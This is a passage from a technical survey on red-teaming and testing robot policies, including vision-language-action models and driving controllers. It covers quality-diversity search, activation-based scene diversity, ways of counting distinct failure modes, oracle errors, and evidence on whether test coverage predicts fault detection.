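| Default tasks | 96.8% → 89.6% | 96.2% → 93.8% | 98.4% → 95.6% |
| From random search | 29.2% → 48.7% | 56.3% → 78.1% | 77.4% → 88.1% |
| From CMA-ES | 27.9% → 29.8% | 45.8% → 75.8% | 55.0% → 58.0% |
| From Q-DEG | 54.8% → 56.1% | 47.2% → 69.1% | 38.0% → 81.8% |

The largest gain, nearly 44 percentage points, came when π0.5 faced new scenes from the same search that had produced its training data. On scenes from the other two methods, π0.5 gained only 11 and 3 points. The results for OpenVLA-OFT are more convincing because it improved by more than 20 points on all three sets of hard scenes. Its average over the four rows rose to 79.2%, against 64.8% after retraining with CMA-ES's scenes. The two searches had found similar numbers of scenes, so the variety of the scenes is a plausible reason for the difference. For π0.5, Q-DEG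 also supplied more training scenes than CMA-ES, and the average after retraining was only slightly higher (80.9% against 79.1%).

The uniform sampler did better here than Zhao and colleagues suggest. They call it comparable to random search near the defaults, but π0.5 averaged 75.7% after retraining on its roughly 180 usable scenes, against 68.7% with random search. On the scenes from CMA-ES it reached 60.2%, slightly more than with Q-DEG. A simple sampler may provide much of the benefit for a policy strong enough to succeed occasionally in extreme scenes, but it would have been useless for π0-FAST.

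### Evidence for using activations

Zhao and colleagues chose their layer based on *SAFE* (2025), which trains a failure detector on a VLA's final-layer activations during a rollout. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) test distances more directly in *Predictive Red Teaming*. They took two grasping policies, each with a success rate of about 65%, and considered twelve changes, including coloured light, new objects, a person close to the table and a different table height. For each change, they used an image generator to edit 100 camera images, then computed the cosine distance between each edited image's activations and those of the most similar training images. The predicted failure rate was the share of images whose distance exceeded a threshold, which they set so that the prediction matched the actual failure rate under normal conditions.

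The predictions were fairly good when tested in more than 500 trials on a real robot. Across the twelve changes, the rank correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, with average errors of 10 and 19 percentage points. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made hardly any difference. The method correctly predicted that the change in table height would reduce success more. A general image encoder might well have ranked the two the other way round, since a person takes up much more of the picture.

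These distances are measured from a test image to the training images, so they indicate how unfamiliar a scene is to the policy. Two unfamiliar scenes can be far apart from each other and still make the arm miss the object in the same way. The evidence therefore supports using activations to find hard scenes more than using them to count different kinds of failure.

### Dangerous scenes that share a cell

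Some differences between tests don't affect the activations. Majumdar and colleagues point out that their method can't detect a change in an object's mass if the object looks the same. Q-DEG would also put a full can and an empty one in the same cell of its archive, because the first image is identical.

Networks can also ignore visible differences. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that it is possible to change what almost any image depicts without changing an image classifier's hidden activations. If two scenes need different grasps but produce the same activations throughout a robot's policy network, the policy can't choose the right grasp in both. Yet a diversity measure based on activations won't increase when the second scene is added to the test suite.

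*Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the behaviour of VLAs. The researchers changed only the object named in the instruction and kept the scene the same. OpenVLA-OFT never lifted the newly named object, and in 96% of the paired rollouts it lifted the same object first under both instructions. An archive of movements would put both rollouts in one cell, although one is a success and the other a failure. Q-DEG can't find this fault because it never changes the instruction. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (2026) presents a related method that searches over instructions instead.

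MAP-Elites keeps only the worst scene in each cell, so it would keep the failure in this example. But if two scenes with different faults share a cell, it discards the one with the lower failure rate. Q-DEG's two components leave out half of the variance in the activations, which makes shared cells more likely. A tester can avoid losing faults by saving every failing scene and using the archive only to guide the search.

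### Variety along the chosen axes

Even a well-filled archive shows variety only in the features that define it. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) checked this with a second measure in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*. For one policy, which lands a simulated spacecraft, their archive recorded where the craft first touched the ground and how fast it was falling. The second measure was how far apart the failures' final states were, calculated as the average distance from each one to its three nearest neighbours.

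After 5,000 tests, MAP-Elites had filled 189% more cells with failures than random testing. Yet in the quality-diversity searches, the final states of the failures were up to 30% closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many places and then crashed into the same edge of the landscape. Whether these failures count as varied may therefore depend on whether the tester cares about the landing or the crash.

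Part of the 30% may arise simply because MAP-Elites found up to three times as many failures as random testing, and more points in the same space are closer together. On a flat surface, tripling the number of evenly scattered points shortens the distance to the nearest neighbours by about 42%. Comparing equal numbers of failures would show whether this explains part of the 30%.

The choice of axes can also affect the search itself. Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of features on a walking robot, and MAP-Elites beat random testing with all four. Novelty Search, which rewards new behaviour and ignores failure, found up to 90% more failures than random testing with one pair and about 20% fewer with another.

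### Scoring without cells

Cell boundaries cause a further problem. Suppose the cells on one axis are one unit wide. Scenes at 0.99 and 1.01 fill two cells although they are nearly identical, while scenes at 1.01 and 1.99 fill only one. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, replace the cells with a smooth function. If scene n has failure rate fₙ and features bₙ, the value at any point b is

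v(b) = max over n of fₙ × exp(−|b − bₙ|² / 2σ²)

and the Soft QD Score is the integral of v(b) over the whole space. Each scene gets full credit at its own position and less credit further away. With σ = 0.5 and equal failure rates, the first pair of scenes scores 1.02 times as much as a single scene and the second pair 1.67 times as much. Adding a scene never lowers the score. As σ approaches zero, the score becomes proportional to the ordinary QD Score on a very fine grid.

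The benefit should be greatest with many features. Adding a third component to Q-DEG's archive at the same resolution would create a million cells, of which 800 scenes could fill at most 0.08%. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared their search algorithm, SQUAD, with grid-based methods on a mathematical benchmark with 4, 8 and 16 features. The best grid-based methods performed slightly better with 4 features, but SQUAD performed better with 8 and 16. However, the difference in QD Score between SQUAD and one of those methods was not statistically significant.

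In another experiment, on image composition, SQUAD had a Vendi Score of 5.49 and filled 5.68% of the cells. The best grid-based method filled slightly more, 5.85%, but had a Vendi Score of only 3.93 because its solutions clustered in a smaller region. Archive coverage and the Vendi Score can therefore rank two collections differently even when both measures use the same features.

SQUAD isn't yet a replacement for Q-DEG. It needs to calculate how a tiny change in a scene would alter the failure rate and the features, which a simulator with a pass-or-fail verdict seldom allows. The integral is also hard to compute with many features, so SQUAD maximises a simpler lower bound:

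sum of fₙ − sum over pairs of √(fᵢ fⱼ) × exp(−|bᵢ − bⱼ|² / 8σ²)

This works for a search that pushes scenes apart, but it would be a bad way to score a finished suite. Three identical scenes score 0 and four score less than 0, although their true Soft QD Score is the same as for one scene. A tester could instead estimate the integral from random points. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) also mentions an earlier score, from 2022, that uses no cells and serves only for evaluation.

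The tester must still choose σ. Zhao and colleagues suggest that methods like this could search the full space of activations, which would avoid losing information by reducing it to two components. However, scenes that the policy represents identically would still count as one scene.

### Suites built on several policies

Building a test suite can take thousands of rollouts, so developers who regularly train new policies would like to reuse the same suite for each one. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) tested such reuse on four simplified Atari games. Their method runs several policies in each candidate situation. A situation's difficulty is the share of policies that fail, or 0 if all of them fail, since it may then be impossible. An archive groups situations into cells by how much the policies' observations differ from one another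 and how confident the policies are in their actions, and keeps the most difficult situation in each cell.

They first collected failures with MDPFuzz, an existing tool that searches for situations in which one particular policy fails. They then selected situations either with that policy alone or with 15 policies, and tried both suites on 20 other policies of similar strength:

| Game | Failure rate, selected with one policy | Failure rate, selected with 15 policies |
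|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 42% | about 47% |
| Breakout | 24% | about 40% |
| Seaquest | 50% | 61% |
| Space Invaders | 88% | about 94% |

Whether other policies fail in the same situations as the original policy depends heavily on the game. In Breakout, only about a quarter of the other policies failed in a situation where the original had failed. The figure for Space Invaders was 88%, but this may be partly misleading, because only 38% of the situations in that suite were passed by any policy. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the rest can't be solved.

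Using more policies to select tests made the suites harder, but each extra policy helped less than the one before. This is partly because the highest possible difficulty rises more slowly as policies are added, from 0.5 with two policies to 0.8 with five and 0.95 with twenty. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of policies.

Choosing only the hardest situations would have made a narrower suite. When Betten and colleagues took the 2,500 most difficult situations in Asterix without the archive, a single policy accounted for 91% of the passes, so the suite consisted largely of situations that one policy happened to handle well. With the archive, the passes were spread almost evenly over the policies. The archive also raised the number of different states that the policies visited per situation in three of the four games. The number rose from 2.3 to about 31 in Space Invaders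 but fell from 14.4 to 12.2 in Breakout, so the same two axes don't suit every task.

All the policies for a game came from the same training algorithm and script, so they are probably more alike than OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. A reusable suite for VLAs would need policies with different architectures and training data, and each policy would have to run in every candidate scene.

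## Counting distinct failure modes

A search that returns 500 failing scenes may have found many different faults or the same fault 500 times. To find out, testers group the failures into failure modes. A failure mode is a class of failures that testers count as one under some rule. The rule might group failures that share a symptom, a cause, a region of scenes or a repair. Testers have to state their rule because different rules can give very different totals for the same failures.

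### Ten failed grasps

Suppose a policy fails in ten scenes of the pick-up task and an engineer has diagnosed every failure:

| Object | Zone | Light | Symptom | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | near left | normal | closes on air | shifted camera | more varied training images |
| Apple | near left | normal | closes on air | shifted camera | more varied training images |
| Can | near right | normal | grasps a neighbour | shifted camera | more varied training images |
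| Apple | far left | dim | closes on air | dim light | more varied training images |
| Can | far left | dim | grasps a neighbour | dim light | more varied training images |
| Apple | near right | dim | grasps a neighbour | dim light | more varied training images |
| Bottle | near left | normal | drops the object | heavy bottle | firmer grip |
| Bottle | far right | bright | drops the object | heavy bottle | firmer grip |
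| Sponge | near right | bright | drops the object | sponge compresses | firmer grip |
| Sponge | far right | bright | drops the object | sponge compresses | firmer grip |

There are three failure modes by symptom, four by cause and two by repair. If each pairing of zone and light is a region, there are six by region. The count by region depends on the grid, as coverage does. Using the zone alone gives four, and adding the object gives ten.

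The number of repairs needed is probably the most useful total for a developer, who can't be sure of it until the repairs have been tried. *FailSafe* (2025) comes close to counting this way. It defines three failure modes for simulated robot arms (a wrong position, a wrong rotation and no movement) and pairs each failure with a corrective action. Symptoms are easier to record but can be poor evidence of the cause. In *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026), 79% of the 231 failed episodes ended early because the agent reached its limit on planning turns, gave up or wrongly declared success. The paper classifies the underlying errors separately, and most involved manipulation or perception.

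The tester must also decide what counts as one failure. A robot that misses the can, tries again and drops it has failed once if the tester counts rollouts, but twice if the tester counts attempts. *Failing Forward* (2026) analyses 150 failed episodes of a VLA, which contained 424 separate attempts. *BlinkMimic* (2026), which studies a humanoid that copies recorded movements, counts failures by the second of the movement in which they occur. It also spreads each count over the ten preceding seconds, because a fall may start with an earlier drift.

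### Fixed rules over events

Sorting failures by a fixed list of rules is the easiest method to repeat. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) checks each failed episode against such a list in a set order and gives it one primary class. The classes include unusable answers, failed motion planning and declaring the task complete too early. A failure is "out-of-reach", for example, if a single movement ran for more than 1,000 control steps and still ended more than 5 cm short of its target. Changing the 5 cm limit could move failures into the class for other manipulation errors, and changing the order could reclassify any failure that fits two rules.

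The list also limits how many modes a suite can appear to find. *SC3-Eval* (2026) names each failure after the first of three criteria it violates: following the instruction, lifting the object or placing it. It can therefore report at most three modes, however many scenes a generator writes. *Guardian* (2025) has nine, five for planning and four for execution. Fixed rules work well for comparing two suites on known problems, but they put a new kind of failure in the wrong class or in "other".

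### Clustering event sequences in Dynasto

Clustering doesn't need a list of modes in advance. Some of the most detailed examples come from driving, including Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, who tested two driving controllers in a simple highway simulator. They trained a second car to provoke collisions, then used a genetic algorithm to vary the starting positions and speeds. Their method for counting the resulting failures has four steps:

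1. It compares the cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight time steps before each collision, and removes near-duplicates.
2. It converts each remaining failure into a sequence of event codes, one per time step. For example, 6 means that the other car cuts in, 7 that it slows down in front, 999 a collision and 0 no event.
3. It measures the distance between two sequences by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other.
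4. It links each failure to its k nearest neighbours and uses the Leiden algorithm to find groups with many links inside and few between them.

Humeniuk and colleagues found about 200 unique failures per controller, which formed about 12 clusters. After watching videos from these clusters, they described five patterns, such as failing to brake behind a slowing car, and sorted the main ones into two broad categories. A report on the same failures could therefore give the total as 200, 12, 5 or 2.

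More failures didn't always mean many more clusters. For one controller, choosing the starting conditions with the genetic algorithm instead of at random produced 31% more failures. Across both controllers, it produced only about 10% more clusters, and that difference was not statistically significant. Many of the extra failures were probably variations on patterns that also appeared with random starting conditions.

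The count of 200 depends on the threshold for near-duplicates, and the count of 12 clusters depends on k, the number of neighbours. A larger k generally connects more failures and merges clusters. Humeniuk and colleagues set both values using about 100 scenarios that people had already sorted, which at least ties the count to human judgement. Someone testing robot arms would need a similar labelled set.

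The distance between failures also depends on the features chosen. For example, in a failure with the sequence [0, 0, 6, 999], the other car cuts in and a collision follows. Replacing the 6 with a 2, the code for the tested car cutting in, takes one edit, while adding two uneventful steps before the collision takes two. The distance therefore treats a change in which car cut in as smaller than a short delay. Tuning against labelled examples may reduce such errors, but recording each event only once would avoid this one.

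### Failure coverage and entropy in SimFusion

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) use clusters to compare search methods. Their tool selects either a fast, simplified simulator or a slow, accurate one for each driving scenario. To measure diversity, they pooled the failures from all the methods, described each by numbers such as the smallest distance to another road user and the car's top speed, and grouped them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters.

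Failure coverage is the share of these clusters that a method reached. Failure entropy measures how evenly its failures are spread over clusters. The usual formula is

failure entropy = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln k

where pᵢ is the share of the failures in cluster i and k is the number of clusters. It is 1 when every cluster contains equally many failures and close to 0 when nearly all are in one. In an emergency-braking test with a pedestrian, the two measures ranked the methods very differently:

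| Search method | Failures per run | Failure coverage | Failure entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 17 | 23% | 64% |
| Accurate simulator only | 76 | 60% | 80% |
| Surrogate model | 164 | 11% | 91% |
| SimFusion | 247 | 94% | 43% |

The surrogate model, which predicts some results instead of simulating them, led to many failures, but they fell into only a few clusters. Its entropy was still the highest, which suggests that k includes only the clusters a method reached.

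With this definition, finding a new mode can lower the entropy. If a suite for the pick-up task has 50 failures in each of two modes, its entropy is 1. Adding one failure from a third mode reduces it to 0.68. A suite with 91 failures in one mode and one in each of nine others has an entropy of only 0.22, although it has found ten modes. Entropy is useful for checking whether a few modes dominate, but only when considered alongside the number of modes.

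The 94% coverage is a share of the clusters formed from failures that the compared methods found, not of all the system's failure modes. Estimating how many modes nobody has found requires other methods. SimFusion also supplied about half of the failures in this test, so the clusters probably formed largely around its results. HDBSCAN treats failures outside dense groups as noise. Sorokin and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to 3 for one driving system and 6 for the other, so a mode with only two failures would not count.

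Other clustering algorithms, such as k-means, require the tester to choose the number of clusters directly. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) applies k-means to CLIP embeddings of car-interior images. In its question-answering test, guided search and random testing both reached 100% of the failure clusters for three of the five models. With more, smaller clusters, the two methods' coverage might have differed.

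### Clusters of robot failures

Robot arm failures can also be clustered. *DISEIL* (2026), a method for choosing which demonstrations to collect, groups failures by geometry on Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. In one cluster, the block reached the goal almost upside down. In another, the arm never made proper contact, and in the third, it abandoned the block at a moderate angle. The paper cautions that three "is not the number of failure modes on these tasks".

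Whether clustering by region makes sense depends on how the failures are arranged. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) examines several simulated agents, including a humanoid whose starting state has 47 dimensions. Some failures formed solid blocks in the space of starting conditions, while others were scattered points. A block is a natural cluster, but a clustering algorithm may discard a scattered failure as noise or count it as a separate failure mode.

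### Causal grouping in Causal-Fuzzer

Another approach is to group failures by the circumstances that appear to have produced them. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* with Causal-Fuzzer, a tool that tests Baidu's Apollo driving software. The tool divides the car's surroundings into 32 areas, based on eight directions and four distances. At each moment, it records which areas contain another vehicle, whether the car is accelerating, braking, turning or continuing as before, and whether the car or another vehicle has caused a collision.

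A statistical method then estimates which of these variables influence one another, assuming the influences are all linear. Each distinct set of links from the surroundings and the car's action to a violation counts as one failure mode. For example, one set links a vehicle at the right front, a second vehicle at the right rear, and the car's acceleration to a collision caused by another driver.

Tang and colleagues ran each method twice, for ten hours each time, on four kinds of road situation. The averages were:

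| Method | Violations | Distinct combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 36.4 | 6.8 |
| DoppelTest | 42.4 | 5.5 |
| Causal-Fuzzer | 98.4 | 12.9 |

On a straight road, DoppelTest found 77 violations and random testing found 7, but each had 7 distinct combinations. The raw number of violations would have made DoppelTest look eleven times as good.

Tang and colleagues report that Causal-Fuzzer increased violation diversity by 134% over the best baseline, but they calculated this from DoppelTest's average. AV-Fuzzer found the most combinations of the three baselines, and the increase over it is about 91%. Causal-Fuzzer also had an advantage because it rewards scenarios that produce new combinations, but this doesn't explain most of the difference, since a version without that reward still found 11.0 combinations.

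The number of areas affects the count, because merging neighbouring areas can make two combinations identical. The word "causal" also overstates what the method can show. A rollout may contain only one collision, so the estimated links to it probably rest on very little data. Even a correct link describes the traffic around the car rather than the fault in its software, and a single planning error could cause collisions in many traffic arrangements. These totals are therefore closer to a count of regions and symptoms than to a count of causes, such as the four in the grasping example.

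### Labels from a vision-language model

A vision-language model can label failures that are hard to describe with rules or distances. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) uses one to explain each failure, then groups the explanations into modes. For a simulated indoor robot that collided with its surroundings, the groups included thin protruding objects, featureless surfaces and misjudged narrow gaps. Several of the groups matched failure types that researchers had already identified by hand. This is good evidence that the groups are meaningful, but it doesn't show that the number of groups is right.

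*RAPT* (2026) instead uses a fixed list of causes, such as terrain, payload, sensor corruption, delay and a faulty actuator. When a Unitree G1 humanoid fails, a language model receives sensor summaries, joint movements and sometimes an image, and chooses from the list. Its choice is a hypothesis for an operator to check.

The prompt can change the count whether or not it lists the failure modes. A list sets a maximum. Without one, the total depends on how much detail the prompt requests and how readily the grouping step merges similar explanations. Asking what went wrong in the ten failed grasps might produce the three symptoms, while asking why they failed might produce something closer to the four causes. The model may also lack the evidence to identify a cause, since a picture of a dropped bottle doesn't show how much it weighs. A tester can at least relabel the same failures with a reworded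 prompt and see whether the total changes.

### Oracle errors

All these methods start with the failures that an oracle reports, so they can count the oracle's errors as failure modes. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for VLAs, using several AI agents to write an oracle from the task instruction. For "store the bottle of water in the fridge", the oracle checks the simulator's state for each step: opening the fridge, picking up the bottle, placing it inside and closing the fridge. It can therefore identify where the task failed, whereas most benchmark oracles check only the final state.

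Valle and colleagues compared MANGO's oracles with the benchmarks' hand-written ones in 2,814 runs on two benchmarks, one with a simulated humanoid. The verdicts agreed in 91% of runs. MANGO's oracles reported 1,833 failures, including 166 that the hand-written oracles counted as successes. Some of these 166 were real failures. In one task, the robot left a bottle outside a cabinet and the closing door accidentally pushed it in, which satisfied the hand-written oracle. Others were false alarms, often because the generated oracle had passed the wrong parameters to a simulator function.

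False alarms can distort the number of failure modes much more than they distort the failure rate. Suppose the oracle reports 200 failures in the pick-up task, of which 182 are real and belong to 12 modes. The 18 false alarms raise the number of failures by about 10%. But if the false alarms have nothing in common, a clustering method could count each one as a separate mode and raise the number of modes from 12 to 30.

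A repeated error may add only one failure mode but many failures. On one humanoid task, the benchmark's oracle classified 58 runs as failures. MANGO's oracles passed 48 of those runs, and Valle and colleagues traced the disagreement to objects that bounced out of a container because of unrealistic physics.

An oracle can also detect a real failure but assign it to the wrong mode. Valle and colleagues watched videos of failed runs and found that the oracles initially identified the correct step in only 50% of them. Two simulator functions caused some of these errors. One measured an object's height from the ground, so an object resting on a table could count as lifted. After they corrected both functions, accuracy rose to 78% across 336 failures. Accuracy was 100% on LIBERO_10 but only 70% on the humanoid benchmark, so counting modes by failed step would still be unreliable there.

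Even a correct oracle may have an adjustable threshold, which can change how many failures there are to group. In Sorokin and Friedl's question-answering test, guided search produced an 88% failure rate for GPT-5-Chat when every answer had to be right, but a 0% rate when the pass mark was 0.6 on a weighted score.

### Chance failures

Suppose a policy fails in 5% of rollouts regardless of the scene. Running it once in each of the 288 scenes would produce about 14 failures. A tester who counts every combination of factors as a separate region would then report about 14 failure modes, even though the scenes did not cause the failures.

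*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) tested an AI agent with each of two robot policies on the same 510 manipulation episodes. The two versions failed together in 164 episodes, close to the 168 expected if their failures were independent within each task. Some tasks were clearly harder than others, but the scene within a task seems to have made little difference, so grouping these failures by scene would mostly sort them by chance.

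Repeated rollouts help separate chance failures from genuine problems. If the tester runs each of the 288 scenes four times and counts only those with at least two failures, the expected number of chance entries falls from about 14 to 4. Requiring three failures reduces it to about 0.1 but would miss many genuine problems. A scene in which the policy fails half the time has only a 31% chance of producing at least three failures in four rollouts, compared with 69% for at least two.

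The simulator may not produce the same result every time. Valle and colleagues found that replays of recorded demonstrations sometimes ended differently because of small variations in the contact between objects. It is therefore worth repeating a rollout even when the policy is deterministic.

### Impossible scenes

A scene where success is impossible may create a failure mode that no change to the policy can remove. Valle and colleagues excluded 216 humanoid runs because the simulator could not restore the starting scene. If they had counted these runs as failures, a rule-based method might well have grouped them into a separate failure mode.

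Humeniuk and colleagues check feasibility before counting failures. They discard a collision if the other car cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance, or hit the tested car from behind while accelerating. When both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, their formula gives a safe distance of 10 metres, which is a fixed 5 metres plus the distance covered in a 0.2-second reaction time. When the car behind is travelling at 29 metres per second and the one in front at 20, the safe distance is about 55 metres. A collision after a cut-in at 30 metres could therefore count as a valid failure at the first pair of speeds but not at the second.

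Checking failures in a more accurate simulator can remove other artefacts from the count. In paired tests, Sorokin and colleagues found that only 6.5% to 9.3% of the failures from fast simulators also occurred in accurate ones. They therefore confirmed every failure in an accurate simulator before counting it.

To remove impossible scenes from a robot arm's tests, a tester can require the policy to succeed at least once in each scene, as Zhao and colleagues do with their four rollouts. But this also removes any scene in which a real fault makes the policy fail every time. If another policy or a motion planner succeeded in that scene on the same robot, the tester would know the scene is feasible and could keep the failure.

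## Whether covering more of the situation space finds more failures

Testers often assume that a suite with wider coverage will find more failures. *Towards Reliable AI* (2023), for instance, defines coverage for driving tests as the share of a bounded map of possible scenarios that a suite occupies. It suggests that raising this share would make the suite more effective, especially in areas where bugs are likely. Researchers on ordinary software have a standard way of checking such claims:

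1. They take a program with a known list of faults, usually by adding the faults themselves.
2. They build many test suites for it.
3. They measure each suite's coverage and the share of the known faults it finds.
4. They check whether the suites with higher coverage find more faults.

For a robot policy, a list of known failure modes can replace the faults. The coverage score must not be calculated from failures, or correlating it with the failures found will partly correlate failures with themselves. This rules out the QD Score that Zhao and colleagues maximise, because it is a sum of failure rates.

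### Suites of equal size

Adding scenes to a suite can only raise its coverage and the number of failures it finds. In the pick-up task that Wang and colleagues tested, going from 10 to 1,000 random scenes raised coverage from 0.09 to 1.00. The policies failed in about 88% of scenes on average, so the number of failures per policy would rise from about 9 to about 880. Both figures rise with the number of scenes, so this doesn't show that spreading the objects over the desk helped find failures.

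The same thing can happen when the cells are unrelated to the fault. Suppose that, in the pick-up task with 288 cells, the policy fails whenever the object is lying on its side. The object lies on its side in 1% of the scenes in every cell, and the grid has no variable for this. Random suites of 100 scenes cover about 29% of the cells and find the fault 63% of the time. Random suites of 1,000 scenes cover 97% and find it almost every time. Coverage therefore appears to predict fault detection when suites differ in size, but among suites of the same size, those with higher coverage do no better.

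Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, compared the coverage and effectiveness of test suites for five large Java programs. They used a tool to create thousands of faulty versions of each program through small changes, such as negating a condition. They drew 31,000 suites at random from the developers' tests, 1,000 for each combination of program and suite size. Coverage was the share of the code that a suite ran, measured in three ways.

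For Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of faults found was 0.94 when suite size was ignored, but ranged from 0.46 to 0.85 among suites of equal size. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, comparing only suites of equal size lowered the correlation from at least 0.80 to practically zero. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can reveal under-tested parts of a program, but high coverage doesn't show that a suite is effective.

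They also calculated the share of faults each suite found among only the faults in code it ran. For the database HSQLDB, ignoring suite size, this share had a correlation of −0.35 with coverage, compared with about 0.8 for the share of all faults. The suites with higher coverage ran a lot of code without detecting the faults in it. A robot test suite could similarly place an object in every zone of the table but miss the policy's failures because the conditions were too easy.

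### Coverage as a score and as a guide

Holding size fixed has problems of its own, according to Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. Developers don't pick tests at random until they reach a certain number, so random suites of equal size are a poor model of what they do. The correlations can also be misleadingly low. If the outcome is simply whether a suite finds one particular fault, and coverage follows a normal distribution, the correlation can't exceed

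r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

where p is the share of suites that find the fault and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The limit is 0.80 when half the suites find the fault and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do.

In the pick-up task, a random suite of 1,000 scenes includes any given cell about 97% of the time. If the policy always fails in one cell and nowhere else, the limit is therefore about 0.40. Nearly all these suites also cover between 95% and 99% of the cells, so their coverage hardly varies. The limit doesn't apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes's results, because they measured the share of thousands of faults that each suite found. It would matter for a robot study that looks for a few failure modes one at a time.

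Chen and colleagues propose building suites by coverage and comparing them with random suites of the same size. For each of 231 real faults in Java programs, they went through the developers' tests in random order and added a test only if it increased coverage. They repeated this 100 times, and on average the resulting suites were more likely to find the fault than random suites of the same size. Coverage can thus be a useful guide to which test to add next, even if it is a poor measure of a finished suite.

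Coverage was a worse guide to which tests to remove. When Chen and colleagues reduced fault-finding suites to smaller ones with the same coverage, many of the smaller suites no longer found the fault. Deleting a robot scene because its cell already contains another scene carries the same risk.

How much coverage helps as a guide depends on the shape of the fault. The table compares 288 random scenes for the pick-up task with 288 scenes chosen so that every cell contains one:

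| Where the policy fails | Chance of finding it, random scenes | Chance of finding it, one scene per cell |
|---|---|---|
| In every scene of one cell | 63% | 100% |
| In every scene of five cells | 99% | 100% |
| In 10% of the scenes of one cell | 9.5% | 10% |
| In 1% of the scenes of every cell | 94% | 94% |

Testing one scene per cell has a large advantage over random scenes only in the first row, where the fault is small and fills its cell completely, as the uniformity premise requires. Random scenes also find large faults, and they do almost as well when a fault fills only part of a cell.

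### Seeded faults in a simulated car

*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) compares guided and random testing on a simple simulated car, which has to reach a target on a small road network without hitting anything, leaving the road or straying into the other lane. Hawkins and Alexander described each map by three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. They divided each distance into six levels, which gives 6³ = 216 cells.

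Both methods generated maps at random. The coverage-guided method considered 20,000 maps and ran only those whose cell was still empty. The random method ran every map it generated, for the same amount of computing time. Hawkins and Alexander ran each map seven times, each time with a different fault in the car's software, such as halving the distance at which it could detect road markings. These are the averages over five repetitions:

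| | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps run | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells covered | 80% | 36% |
| Seeded faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | 27% | 20% |
| Faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

Coverage-guided testing more than doubled the coverage but found no additional faults. Each of its maps revealed slightly more faults than those in random testing, but it ran fewer maps. In total, about 860 of its runs revealed a fault, compared with about 980 for random testing.

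Even the small advantage per map may have little to do with coverage. The guided maps were 16 percentage points more likely to reveal each of two faults that affect overtaking, but only 3 to 6 points more likely to reveal the others. The guided method had to include long journeys to fill the cells at the far end of the distance scale, and long journeys give the car more opportunities to overtake. A random generator that favoured long journeys might have done as well.

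In a separate experiment, Hawkins and Alexander varied the number of candidate maps between 200 and 2,500, which produced suites with coverage between about 38% and 68%. They compared coverage with the share of runs that found a fault and got an r² of 0.17, so coverage accounted for about a sixth of the variation in that share. Using a share instead of a count removes most of the effect of suite size, but it measures how often faults appeared, not how many different ones did, so finding one rare fault would hardly have raised a suite's score.

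Hawkins and Alexander, who had helped propose situation coverage four years earlier, wrote that the results were not what they had hoped for. They attributed this to the faults being too easy. They had seeded 20 faults but used only the seven that were easiest to trigger, because the car's software was immature and about a third of runs had an accident even without a seeded fault. They counted a fault as found if its code ran and an accident followed, so unrelated accidents could count too. If the code for all seven faults had run every time, such accidents alone would have produced about 2.3 "found" faults per map.

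The explanation is convincing, though limited. One in five random maps revealed all seven faults, so a set of ten would have included at least one such map 89% of the time. With 218 maps, another method could not have found more faults.

They also predict that coverage will help more with mature software and with faults that need several conditions or a particular sequence of events. The experiment gives little evidence for this. The guided method has an advantage on harder faults only if the conditions that trigger them correspond to particular cells, and the three map distances that define the cells have no obvious connection to most software faults.

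### Seven failure patterns in a surgical robot

Jiang and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, in which a simulated surgical robot withdraws a needle from an eye through a fixed entry port. Each test starts from a needle position given by three task coordinates (two angles and a depth). A grid divides these coordinates into 5,075 cells, one for each combination of 725 feasible directions and seven depths. A cell counts as covered when a test starts in it.

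A run fails if the tip of the needle enters the surrounding tissue. Jiang and colleagues sorted the failures by the regions the tip had passed through up to that point, which gave seven patterns. In the most common pattern, the tip goes straight from inside the eye into the tissue. In one of the rare ones, it leaves the eye safely, slips back into the entry channel and then hits the tissue.

They chose the tests in three ways. One method ran a single test in each cell, another sampled at random, and the third was a genetic search, which repeatedly varies and recombines tests to cause more failures. They also used the random and genetic methods with two other descriptions of the starting position: the tip's position in space and a compressed version of the motor settings.

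| Method | Description of the start | Tests | Coverage per run | Failures | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test per cell | task coordinates | 5,075 | 100% | 458 | 3 |
| Random | task coordinates | 18,412 | 52.2% | 624 | 6 |
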